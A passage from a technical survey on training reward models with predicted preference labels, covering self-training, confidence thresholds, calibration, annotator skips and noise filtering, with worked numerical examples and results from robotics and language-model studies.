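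These experiments compare finished reward models, so they don't show individual errors growing step by step. More direct evidence comes from language models that train on the majority vote of their own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such models become more consistent without becoming more correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that masking the wrong labels stabilises training.

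### When self-training removes errors

If wrong labels always spread, self-training would never improve on the model that produced them, and it often does. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a student model can be more accurate than its labelling model without any new human labels. They acknowledge that a student could also amplify the mistakes, and their theorem gives two conditions that rule this out:

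- **Right labels surround the wrong ones.** The labelling model gets fewer than a third of the examples in each class wrong. Any group of examples in a class, up to the size of the largest share of mistakes, also has a neighbourhood more than three times as large as the group. Two examples are neighbours if slight alterations can make them the same.
- **The classes are well separated.** Slightly altering an example almost never changes its correct label. Write μ for the share of examples where it can.

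The student must also train on more than the predicted labels. Its loss has to include a penalty for giving different answers to an example and its altered copies. Let c be the growth factor in the first condition, or one divided by the largest share of wrong labels in any class if that is smaller. The best student then satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labelling model's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

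Suppose the labelling model is wrong on 15% of each class and c is 6. If the classes are perfectly separated (μ = 0), the student's error is at most 6%. If μ is 1%, the limit rises to 8.4%, and above 3.75% the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. At c = 3 the first factor equals 1, so neighbourhoods must be more than three times as large.

The proof relies on a majority of correct neighbours, like the three in the earlier example. A student that has to treat neighbours alike can repeat a group of wrong labels only by contradicting the larger number of right labels around them, so correcting the group gives a lower loss. However, the result applies to the student with the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training may not find.

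For comparisons, the two classes are "A wins" and "B wins", an example is a pair of segments, and SURF's cropping corresponds to the consistency penalty. The first condition is plausible when mistakes are scattered, but much less so for a systematic mistake like the overrated stride, which can mislabel a whole cluster of similar pairs and leave few correct labels nearby. Wei and colleagues found evidence for the first condition in computer-generated images, where misclassified pictures had correctly classified neighbours. The second condition is also in doubt, since Kang and colleagues argue that a tiny difference between two segments can reverse a person's preference.

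## When a predicted label does more harm than a gap

A wrong predicted label can harm the reward model more than a missing label would. Whether it does depends on how many predictions are wrong and whether their errors cancel out or all lean in the same direction.

### Counting labels on one kind of pair

Suppose annotators compare ten pairs of the same kind, such as a long stride (A) against a short one (B), and the reward model gives all ten the same probability p that A wins. Seven answers are for A and three for B. Each label pushes the score difference by its weight times (m − p), so training comes to rest where the pushes add up to zero:

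p = weight of the labels for A ÷ weight of all labels

With the human answers alone, p is 7/10, or 70%. The table shows what happens when a program adds 40 predicted labels for pairs of this kind.

| Labels | Probability of A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human answers, seven for A | 70% | 0.85 |
| plus 40 predicted labels, all for A | 94% | 2.75 |
| plus 40 predicted labels, half for A and half for B | 54% | 0.16 |
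| plus 40 predicted labels, all for B | 14% | −1.82 |
| plus 40 predicted labels, all for B, at weight 0.1 | 50% | 0 |

Guesses no better than coin flips shrink the score difference to about a fifth of its size, but A stays ahead. Forty wrong guesses for B put B ahead. Even at a tenth of the weight, they bring the model to even odds, erasing everything it learned from the ten answers. If the program had left the gaps empty, the model would have stayed at 70% for A.

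Wrong predicted labels that all favour the less popular answer reverse the model's preference once their combined weight exceeds the annotators' margin. With seven human answers for A and three for B, the margin is four, so five wrong labels at full weight are enough. With a six-to-four split, three are enough. Fewer wrong labels are therefore needed to reverse the preference on pairs that people find hard to judge.

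Even correct guesses do harm by overstating how strongly annotators prefer A. Forty labels for A raise its predicted probability of being chosen to 94%, although annotators chose it only 70% of the time. A policy that has to weigh long strides against something else, such as the risk of falling over, would then overvalue them.

Because SURF averages each part of its loss, 40 wrong labels that all passed its threshold would together weigh only as much as the ten answers, and A would end at 35%. A model fitted to these ten answers alone would never predict B. The wrong labels have to come from an earlier stage of training, or from other pairs in which a feature B shares with the winners happened to affect the choice.

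Most gaps concern behaviour for which there are no human answers. The reward model still scores that behaviour, and the policy still trains on the score. Leaving the gap keeps this untested score as it is, while filling it with a predicted label reinforces the score. If the score is wrong, reinforcing it means that more human answers are needed to correct it.

### What skips, ties and mistakes cost

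Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because earlier experiments had mostly used simulated annotators that never made a mistake. Their basic annotator prefers the segment with the higher total of true reward. Five variants each change one thing:

- **Skip:** the annotator discards the pair if neither segment's total reaches a threshold.
- **Equal:** the annotator calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold.
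- **Mistake:** the annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Stochastic:** the annotator draws each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most of its errors fall on close pairs.
- **Myopic:** the annotator gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, as if it remembered the end of the clip best.

Both thresholds are 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment. If the policy collects a reward of 400 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 per 50-step segment, so both thresholds are 2. The skipping annotator then discards a pair if neither segment's reward reaches 2, and the tying annotator calls a tie if the two rewards differ by less than 2. The thresholds rise as the policy improves, so a pair that would have been given a preference early in training could later be discarded or called a tie.

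Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on two walking robots, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs per condition. They scored each policy by dividing its return by that of a policy trained on the true reward, using the success rate for the arm. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying annotators, whose recorded answers are all correct. They often did badly with Mistake and Stochastic, the two annotators that pick the wrong winner at random. On Quadruped, skips and ties produced better policies than perfect answers.

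The rerun at Apple that compared SURF with PEBBLE also covered these annotators, and it gives exact scores. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an early account of the rerun, describes an important change to the skipping annotator, which discards 10% of the pairs at random, whatever the segments look like. The mistaken annotator answers a random 10% of the pairs wrongly.

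This is close to a direct comparison of a missing label with a guessed one. A tenth of the answers are missing with skipping, correct with perfect answers, and wrong with mistakes. The table gives PEBBLE's scores on the same scale as before, where 1 matches training on the true reward.

| Task | Pairs shown | 10% left out | All correct | 10% wrong | Close pairs called ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
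| Walker | 500 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
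| Average | | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Throwing away a tenth of the answers at random can't add information, so the first column's small lead over the second is probably chance. A difference of this size isn't surprising when the ten runs in most conditions have a standard deviation of around 0.2. The loss from including wrong answers rather than leaving them out is much larger, averaging 0.17, and it appears in every row.

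These figures give a rough break-even accuracy. Let g be the gain from filling the gap correctly and l the loss from filling it wrongly. If the result changes in proportion to the share of correct guesses, guessing pays only when

accuracy > l ÷ (g + l)

In the rerun, l was about 0.17 and g was too small to measure. Even if the true gain were 0.03, the guesses would have to be right more than 85% of the time to do more good than harm. Liu and colleagues' unscreened labels were right 84% to 87% of the time on a simulated hand. The estimate applies only when a small share of the answers is missing. SURF fills in many pairs for each one an annotator has answered, so the potential gain is larger, especially with only 50 or 100 answers.

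Random mistakes mostly cancel out, as the earlier count suggests, but only when several answers cover the same kind of pair. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half are wrong is below 0.2% with ten answers and 10% with one. A few hundred comparisons spread over everything a four-legged robot can do probably leave many kinds of behaviour with one answer or none, so random mistakes can still do a lot of harm. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels on Walker, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, but found only marginal gains.

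Labels that allowed ties did better than perfect answers in all eight rows. This is probably because the perfect annotator has to name a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the hard label then pushes the two scores apart as if the difference were large. Lee and colleagues also found that the best ways of choosing pairs for Quadruped, which favour pairs the reward model is unsure about, produced more ties than the others. SURF's predicted labels always name a winner, so on a pair that a person would have called a tie, they can do harm even if they pick the segment that is very slightly better.

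SURF lost most of its advantage over PEBBLE when annotators were less reliable. In the rerun, SURF averaged 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53 across perfect, mistaken, stochastic and tying annotators. In the ten conditions described earlier, where all answers were perfect, the averages were 0.55 and 0.46. PEBBLE averaged higher with the worse annotators, so the two sets of conditions probably cover different tasks or budgets, and only SURF's lead within each set is worth comparing.

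Wrong answers don't always affect the final policy. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave scripted users different preferences about how a simulated robot should move, and combined all of B-Pref's flaws in the users' answers. With 12 users and an ordinary reward model for each, average satisfaction was about 0.25 with both perfect and flawed answers. With 100 users, it was 0.26 with perfect answers and 0.23 with flawed ones. Kim and Choi argue that the main difficulty in this setting is training a policy on the reward model, even when that model is accurate. If they are right, better labels would make little difference here.

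### Answers that are missing for a reason

The Apple rerun removed answers at random, but people don't skip at random. Statisticians call the harmless kind of skipping "missing at random". Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) assume this about votes on language models in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. For a given prompt and pair of models, it means that people would prefer the first model just as often in the comparisons without a vote as in those with one. They also assume positivity, which means that every pair has some chance of getting a vote.

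When the first assumption fails, answers are missing not at random. For example, 100 annotators might compare a fluent but wrong answer (A) with a correct but technical one (B). If all of them judged the pair, 40 would choose A and 60 would choose B. But half of those 60 skip it because they find B too hard to check.

The data now contain 40 answers for A and 30 for B, so a reward model fitted to them gives A a 57% chance. The missing answers have already pushed this estimate above the true figure of 40%. If the model then fills in the 30 skips with hard labels, it guesses A every time, and its estimate rises to 70%. All 30 guesses are wrong because the reason for skipping was connected with the preference. If people had skipped for unrelated reasons, such as a slow internet connection, the recorded answers would still have favoured B, and so would the guesses.

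Dropping ties from a dataset has a similar effect, because whether a pair stays in then depends on its answer. B-Pref's skipping rule instead breaks the positivity assumption, because the annotator never answers when both segments are poor enough. For those pairs, the reward model can only extrapolate from better behaviour.

Pairs that nobody was asked about are usually less of a problem than pairs an annotator skipped. If a program picks at random which pairs to ask about, whether a pair was picked is unrelated to what the answer would have been. If it picks pairs by how much several reward models disagree, its choice depends on recorded segments and predictions, which a researcher can inspect and allow for. An annotator's reason for skipping a pair usually isn't recorded. Statistical corrections that need answers to be missing at random may therefore work for unasked pairs but fail for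 skipped ones.

### Where people hesitate, the model is often weak too

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found that human labellers agreed with the true reward less often when the two segments they compared were closer in reward. The labellers watched clips of 50 steps, about 1.5 seconds each, and picked the one in each pair that better achieved a stated goal. For the Cheetah robot, they picked the clip in which it moved faster or, if the speeds were similar, covered more ground. They judged 60 pairs at each size of difference in true reward.

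The researchers did the labelling, following detailed instructions on tasks they knew well. Ordinary annotators would probably do worse, or skip more often if allowed to.

These pairs are also hard for reward models to predict. Mu and colleagues show this for an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same answers, by assuming that each model's scores vary around the true reward by the same amount on every segment. Suppose the predicted score difference is typically off by 0.5. If the true difference is 0, the models' predicted probabilities that a person prefers the first segment typically range from about 38% to 62%. If it is 4, they range only from about 97% to 99%. The predictions therefore vary most on close pairs, although in practice they may also vary on a pair with a clear winner if the training data contains little similar behaviour.

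Methods that choose their questions by this disagreement therefore tend to pick the pairs that people find hardest. Mu and colleagues measured this with a simulated annotator that answers at random when two whole runs of behaviour earn nearly the same reward. In their strictest setting, that meant within 30% of the recent average return. When disagreement decided which pairs to ask about, the annotator could tell only 24% to 36% of them apart, depending on the task.

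This result helps explain why choosing uncertain pairs worked so well in B-Pref. There, an annotator that saw little difference between two options could call a tie, which gave the model correct information. An annotator that has to choose produces noise on the same pairs. In one of Mu and colleagues' tests, SURF scored 488 with 2,000 answers and 468 with 10,000, so more answers of this kind did not help.

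The harm from a wrong guess depends on why the annotator hesitated. If two segments are nearly equal, ranking them in the wrong order does little direct harm, because the policy would do about as well with either. The damage comes from training on a hard label, which teaches the reward model an exaggerated difference that it then applies to other pairs with the same features.

A confusing pair, such as one where the pendulum has drifted off the screen, can hide a large difference, so a wrong prediction may do much more harm. If the reward model takes exact positions as input, it may have the pendulum's location even when the annotator can't see it, which is a reason to trust its prediction. But few of its training labels cover pendulums in that position, because annotators kept skipping those pairs.

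When both segments are bad, a predicted label can mislead the reward model even if it correctly identifies the better one. Training on a label that prefers C to D raises C's score, even though the annotator would have rejected both. The model may raise that score partly by giving more reward to the feature that made C unacceptable.

### Unasked pairs and skipped pairs

SURF labels a random selection of pairs that people were never asked to compare. Many of these are easy, such as an upright robot against a fallen one. Easy pairs are much less common among those that people skip.

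Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. If 80% of the unasked pairs are clear, the model labels 88% of them correctly. If only 10% of the skipped pairs are clear, it labels 63.5% of those correctly. That puts it above the rough break-even of 85% on unasked pairs and far below it on skipped ones. Even on unasked pairs, predicted labels don't always help. In a control run for one language-model method, plain self-training lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2%.

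Direct tests of predicted labels on skipped pairs are hard to find, and the design of many experiments rules them out. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, build on B-Pref's Mistake annotator and let annotators prefer either segment or call a tie, but not skip. Kim and Choi include skips but discard those pairs.

The experiment would be easy to run with B-Pref, because the true answer is available for every pair a simulated annotator skips. A researcher could train one reward model without the skipped pairs, a second that adds them with its own predicted labels, and a third that adds them with the true labels. Comparing the third model with the first would show how much the true labels help, and comparing the second with the first would show whether the predicted labels achieve some of that improvement or make the model worse. With human annotators, the researcher could give the skipped pairs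 to an expert with more time and count how many of the predicted labels the expert agrees with.

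## Keeping only the predictions the model is confident in

The most common safeguard against wrong predicted labels is a confidence threshold, such as SURF's 0.99 or 0.999. It removes predictions near 50%, which are usually the least reliable, but keeps any mistake the model makes with high confidence.

### Three rounds with a language model

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply a threshold to comparisons of text. Their method, SSRM, works as follows:

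1. Train a language model on the labelled pairs. It reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and answers with the letter of the better one. The order of the responses is random, so the model can't learn to favour a position.
2. Have the trained model judge every unlabelled pair, and take the likelier letter as the predicted label.
3. Keep the label if the model gave that letter a probability of at least 0.8.
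4. Go back to the original language model and train it on the labelled pairs plus the kept ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

Because of the restart in step 4, SSRM's labels are used to train a model that has not yet learned to compare responses, so the model can still learn a lot from them. In SURF, a label that passes the threshold barely changes the reward model.

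He et al. pooled about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, received one-sixteenth of the labels, and the smaller Gemma-2B received a quarter. A third model, PairRM, could already compare responses, so it trained only on its own predictions for a separate pool of pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better response on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs on which guessing would score 50%.

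| Model | Labels used in training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1/16 of the real labels | 96.1 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 1/16, plus predictions (round 3) | 98.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 1/4 of the real labels | 98.0 | 59.2 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama3-8B | all real labels | 98.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
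| Gemma-2B | 1/4 of the real labels | 90.8 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 1/4, plus predictions (round 1) | 95.3 | 37.1 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 1/4, plus predictions (round 3) | 94.4 | 35.7 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2B | all real labels | 95.0 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| PairRM | as released | 90.2 | 53.3 | 39.8 | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| PairRM | predictions only (round 3) | 91.5 | 43.0 | 88.9 | 57.1 | 70.1 |

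Adding predicted labels closed 88% of the gap in score between training on few labels and training on all of them for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. Training Llama on a quarter of the real labels alone gave nearly the same score in every category as adding predicted labels, so the predicted labels helped about as much as 131,000 more real ones. He and colleagues started Llama from one-sixteenth of the labels because a quarter already left little room for improvement, so the gain from a larger starting set would probably have been smaller.

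Only 8% of Llama's unlabelled pairs passed the confidence threshold in the first round, but 47% passed in the third. A Gemma-2B policy trained on SSRM's labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions graded by GPT-4. It scored 1.76 when trained on labels from the model that had seen only a quarter of the real labels.

### Scores that fell

PairRM's score on Chat Hard fell from 53.3 to a low of 38.4 in the second round, then rose to 43.0. At both of these lower scores, it picked the worse response more often than the better one. Gemma's Reasoning score fell from 51.6 to 41.4 in the first round, then rose to 68.1 in the second.

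He and colleagues attribute Gemma's low Chat Hard score to response length. Wordier responses tend to be preferred in Chat and simpler ones in Chat Hard, so a small model that gets better at one may get worse at the other. Self-training seems to have contributed little to the low score. Gemma's Chat Hard score fell from 50.0 to 36.0 while it trained on real labels, then hardly changed during self-training, and training on all the real labels gave 37.5.

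PairRM's drop is harder to explain this way, because its Chat score rose by only one point while Chat Hard fell by ten. Self-training may have amplified a preference for long responses. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the longer response's score. If the better response leads by 1.0 on quality and is also longer, the total difference is 1.5, the model is 82% confident, and the label passes a threshold of 0.8. If the better response is shorter, the difference is 0.5, the confidence is 62%, and the label fails the threshold even though it is just as correct. The longer response is then preferred more often among the kept labels than in the full set of predictions, and the next model learns a stronger preference for length.

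This is only a possibility, since He and colleagues don't report the lengths of the responses in the kept pairs. Llama's Chat Hard score rose from 40.8 to 59.2, so self-training doesn't always have this effect. Gemma's Reasoning score recovered, which shows that an early error can also disappear. SSRM relabels the whole pool in every round, so a wrong label remains only if the retrained model makes the same mistake again.

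### When confidence matches accuracy

A threshold of 0.8 should let through at most 20% wrong labels. That holds only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, computes it by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence:

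calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |share that were right − average confidence|)

A model can have a low average calibration error and still be seriously overconfident on the predictions that become labels. Suppose it makes 800 predictions with 70% confidence, of which 71% are right, and 200 with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right. Its calibration error is only 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. But a confidence threshold of 0.9 keeps only the second group, where 15% of the labels are wrong instead of the 5% that the model's confidence implies.

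*RewardUQ* finds calibration errors below 0.1 for reward models built on two sizes of the language model Qwen3. The smaller models gave most of their predictions close to even odds and were slightly overconfident in the few they were sure of. The larger models were more overconfident, which the paper suggests is why its combined measure of accuracy and confidence improved less and less with size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a wider range of calibration errors, from 26.7% for a general language model to 5.2% for its best reward model, but it measures confidence in rating single answers as bad, normal or good.

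A reward model can easily become overconfident under the Bradley–Terry formula. Doubling every score doesn't change any predicted winner, but it raises a confidence of 92% to 99%. Long training on hard labels can scale up the scores in this way, so more predictions pass the threshold without any of them becoming more accurate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting reward scores into calibrated probabilities, and *PerSPL* fits such a conversion for each user. The conversion needs real answers to check against, and few of these may be for pairs above the confidence threshold. With 20 such pairs, a model that is right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of getting at least 19 right and so appearing at least 95% accurate.

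A conversion of this kind also can't separate a right prediction from a wrong one made with the same confidence. *CoVar* (2026) describes this problem in image classifiers and adds a second signal, based on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. A comparison has only two options, so there is no such spread to measure.

In SSRM, Gemma was underconfident over the middle of the range after training on a quarter of the labels, so the threshold rejected many good labels. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy much better. Training on hard labels pushes predictions towards the extremes, which corrects underconfidence at first but could make the model overconfident if the training continued.

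Even accurate predicted labels may do little to improve a model. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.95 kept mostly distinctive photographs and rejected ambiguous scenes of mixed cloud. The predicted labels brought limited improvement, which the paper attributes mainly to how little new information they contained. Training a reward model on only the comparisons it is most confident about could have the same problem.

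### The bias that remains with perfect calibration

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an outcome differs between two groups, but knows which group only a few of the people belong to. A classifier predicts the group for everyone else, and the researcher treats the more likely group as the true one. If the true difference is 10 and 20% of the people in each predicted group actually belong to the other, the measured difference is 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6.

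Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives the general formula for this kind of regression:

measured effect = κ × true effect, where κ = average of (h × s) ÷ average of h²

Here s is the part of the predicted probability that the control variables, such as age, don't explain, and h is the corresponding part of the hard label. The researcher can compute κ from the unlabelled data before estimating the effect. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated probabilities, κ was only 0.25 at a cut-off of 0.5. Using the probabilities themselves as soft labels recovered the full effect.

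Kurbucz also tested discarding cases whose predicted group is uncertain, as SURF and SSRM do with uncertain pairs. A confidence threshold of 0.75 kept 913 of 3,000 cases and gave a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.048 for soft labels on all the cases. A threshold of 0.95 kept only 57 cases, and the error rose to 21.9 because so little data remained.

Hard labels can be nearly harmless if the classifier is accurate. On census records of 30,162 people, with 2,000 labelled, κ was about 0.92. Hard labels had a lower error than soft ones, but ignoring the unlabelled records worked best.

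Neither the value of κ nor the direction of the bias carries over to reward models. Mistakes in the predicted label shrink the estimated effect in this regression because the label is an explanatory variable. A reward model is instead trained to predict the label, and a hard label tends to exaggerate the difference between two options. Kurbucz also considers only one round of labelling, so the analysis leaves out confirmation bias.

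A hard label still erases the difference between 80% and 99% confidence, however accurate those figures are. The formula also requires calibration within each kind of case. A reward model's confident predictions could be right 90% of the time when they favour the longer response and 100% of the time when they favour the shorter one. If it makes equally many of each, 95% are right overall, but every wrong label favours the longer response, so the errors don't cancel out.

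### Agreement between several reward models

A reward model trained on few labels may make confident predictions about behaviour its training data barely covers. Liu and colleagues therefore train three reward models on the same 100 labels and keep a predicted label only if the average of the three models' probabilities for it exceeds a confidence threshold and their standard deviation stays below a limit.

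Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.85 and the limit on disagreement is 0.05. If the models give the predicted winner probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, the label passes both filters. If they give 0.97, 0.96 and 0.70, the average is almost the same, but the program discards the label because the models disagree too much.

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels on three tasks for a simulated hand.

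| Filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Agreement only | 85.1% |
| Confidence only | 86.0% |
| Both | 87.4% |

Filtering by agreement alone didn't help, perhaps because it accepts pairs on which all three models have equally low confidence. Together the filters reduced the share of wrong labels from 14.6% to 12.6%. The improvements stated in the paper's text, 2.8% to 6.9%, are larger than these accuracies support. Policies for the walking and running tasks scored 5.6% higher on average with filtered labels than with unfiltered ones.

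For the hand tasks (third row), Liu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95. At most 5% of the labels that passed should have been wrong, but 14% were.

It also shows that the three models share most of their errors. Three probabilities can average more than 0.95 only if each is above 0.85, so all three models chose the same winner for every label that passed. If each model were wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, only about 0.5% of their unanimous choices would be wrong, but the actual rate was almost 30 times as high.

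This is to be expected from models trained on the same few answers. If long strides happened to win every answered pair that contained them, each model would learn to reward them, and the agreement filter would not reject the resulting predictions. The filter detects differences in how the models extend the labels to new behaviour, but it can't detect a false pattern in the labels.

Language models can also share errors from their earlier training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward models built from the same pretrained model with reward models built from different ones. Reward models built from the same pretrained model agreed more with one another and overrated the same responses, which the others scored clearly lower.

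Reward models trained on the same data can score the same response differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, and the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of this variance may be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change its predictions. *RewardUQ* keeps average scores near zero for this reason. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of scores.

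The best settings depend on the task. With one of the two learning algorithms, raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the policy's score on a walking task from 78.4 to 70.6, but raised it on a hand task from 127.0 to 130.6. Liu and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew the true reward. Someone who needs human comparisons because there is no reward function can't choose a threshold this way.

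### Filtering the answers that people gave

Cheng and colleagues apply a similar filter to human answers, on the assumption that some are mistakes. Their method, RIME, looks at the probability q that the reward model gives to the annotator's answer. For an answer that names a winner, the loss is −ln q, and RIME treats the answer in one of three ways:

- **Keep it** if the loss is below a lower limit.
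- **Drop it** if the loss is above the lower limit but not above 6.9.
- **Reverse it** if the loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave the annotator's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.

The lower limit comes from the answers that RIME already treats as correct. If the largest loss among them is 0.3, the model gives each of them a probability of at least 74%. If it does equally well on every correct answer, it gives any wrong answer a probability of at most 26%, which means a loss of at least 1.35. RIME adds a margin to this figure because a correct answer about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter first drops answers to which the model gives a probability below 6%, and later those below 16%.

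This worked well against random mistakes. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, RIME scored 838 on Walker, while PEBBLE scored 692. On Button Press, RIME succeeded 86% of the time and PEBBLE succeeded 50% of the time. The two were about equal on Cheetah.

Reversing answers also seems to help. When 30% of the answers were wrong, removing that step from the full method lowered the score on Walker from 741 to 693 and on Button Press from 80% to 51%. Both scores also fell with 10% errors, although the five runs in each condition varied widely.

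A confidently wrong model can reject the answers that could correct it. In the earlier example, six human answers were enough to correct a wrong prediction held with 99% confidence. RIME could drop all six, because the model would give each only a 1% chance of being right. If the model's confidence were 99.9% or more, RIME could reverse all six answers so that they supported the wrong prediction.

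Wrong selections accumulate, so Cheng and colleagues give the reward model a better start by training it, before any human answers arrive, to predict the bonus that the policy earns for exploring new situations. This preparation matters when answers are few. On Walker with 10% errors, the filter without it scored 688, plain PEBBLE scored 749, and the full method scored 909.

Most of these tests used errors that a program inserted at random, so correct labels on similar pairs usually outnumbered wrong ones. Disagreement among real annotators may follow a pattern. If seven annotators prefer a long stride and three consistently prefer a short one, a filter that drops the three annotators' labels removes a real preference, and one that reverses those labels records unanimous support for the long stride.

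Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students gave 100 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of these disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still produced repeated backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. Because people mostly agree on the goal of a backflip, the test doesn't show how the filter would handle answers from annotators who want different things.

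## Choosing comparisons that the model can label correctly

A confidence threshold can only filter guesses about pairs already in the pool. With language models, the policy can write as many new answers to a prompt as a developer wants, so the developer can leave the unlabeled pairs alone and build new ones whose winner is easier to predict.

### The best answer against the worst

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, build these pairs from the two extremes of a large pool. The name combines "worst" and "best" of N. The method works as follows:

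1. Train a labelling model on human comparisons.
2. For each new prompt, have the policy write N answers (64 in the main experiments).
3. Use the labelling model to find the best and the worst of them.
4. Record the best answer as the winner over the worst, and discard the rest.
5. Train a student reward model on human and predicted labels in equal numbers.

The labelling model reads two answers together and picks one, so covering every pair among the 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt. Pace and colleagues run a knockout tournament instead. It compares 32 random pairs, then winners with winners and losers with losers, for a total of 94 comparisons. The student scores one answer at a time, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer.

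The highest- and lowest-scored answers are easier to label correctly because the gap in quality between them is large compared with the model's errors. Suppose the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, and the model's scores add unrelated errors with the same spread. The model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. If it scores 64 answers, the one it scores highest is better than the one it scores lowest more than 99% of the time.

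### The guarantee and its assumption

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Write P(A over B) for the model's probability that A wins and P\*(A over B) for the true probability that an annotator prefers A. Assume that the two never differ by more than ε, for any prompt and any pair of answers. As N grows, the label on the best-against-worst pair is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The proof is short:

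1. With a large enough pool, the model gives the chosen pair at least as high a probability as any other pair of answers the policy could write.
2. The true probability for the chosen pair is at most ε below the model's, so it is at least P(A over B) − ε for any other pair A and B.
3. P(A over B) is itself at most ε below P\*(A over B), so the true probability for the chosen pair is at least P\*(A over B) − 2ε.
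4. If A and B are a pair on which every annotator would agree, P\*(A over B) is 1, which gives 1 − 2ε.

An ε of 0.05 guarantees 90% correct labels, but an ε of 0.25 guarantees only 50%, no better than a coin flip. The last step also needs a prompt with at least one pair that people find obvious. If annotators would agree at most 90% of the time on any pair, the guarantee starts from 90% instead of 100%.

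The argument depends mostly on the assumption that ε covers every pair. A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a few answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer out of 64 makes those answers much more likely to end up in the training data. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick, such as a confident but empty opening, that puts it at the top of any ranking. A random pair includes such an answer about 2% of the time, but a pool of 64 includes one 47% of the time, so nearly half of the recorded winners would contain the trick.

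Some of those labels would still be correct, since an average answer with the trick is better than the worst of the other 63. But the student would also learn from them to reward the trick. The bell-curve calculation doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that the model's errors are unrelated and rarely large.

Pace and colleagues expect that a large enough N could lead to "hacking" of the labelling model, but they saw no sign of it up to N = 64. The share of correct labels, as judged by GPT-4, kept rising with N. This is reassuring, though some responses that exploit the labelling model might also mislead GPT-4.

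### Results on Reddit summaries

The clearest test uses summaries of Reddit posts. Pace and colleagues trained a reward model on half of the human comparisons, then added predicted labels for pairs chosen in three ways. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out human labels, both overall and when the annotators were confident. For the last column, the reward model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, and a separate model trained on human comparisons judged whether this was better than a single summary from the same policy.

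| Training data | All human answers | Confident human answers | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| plus random pairs (plain self-training) | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| plus best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

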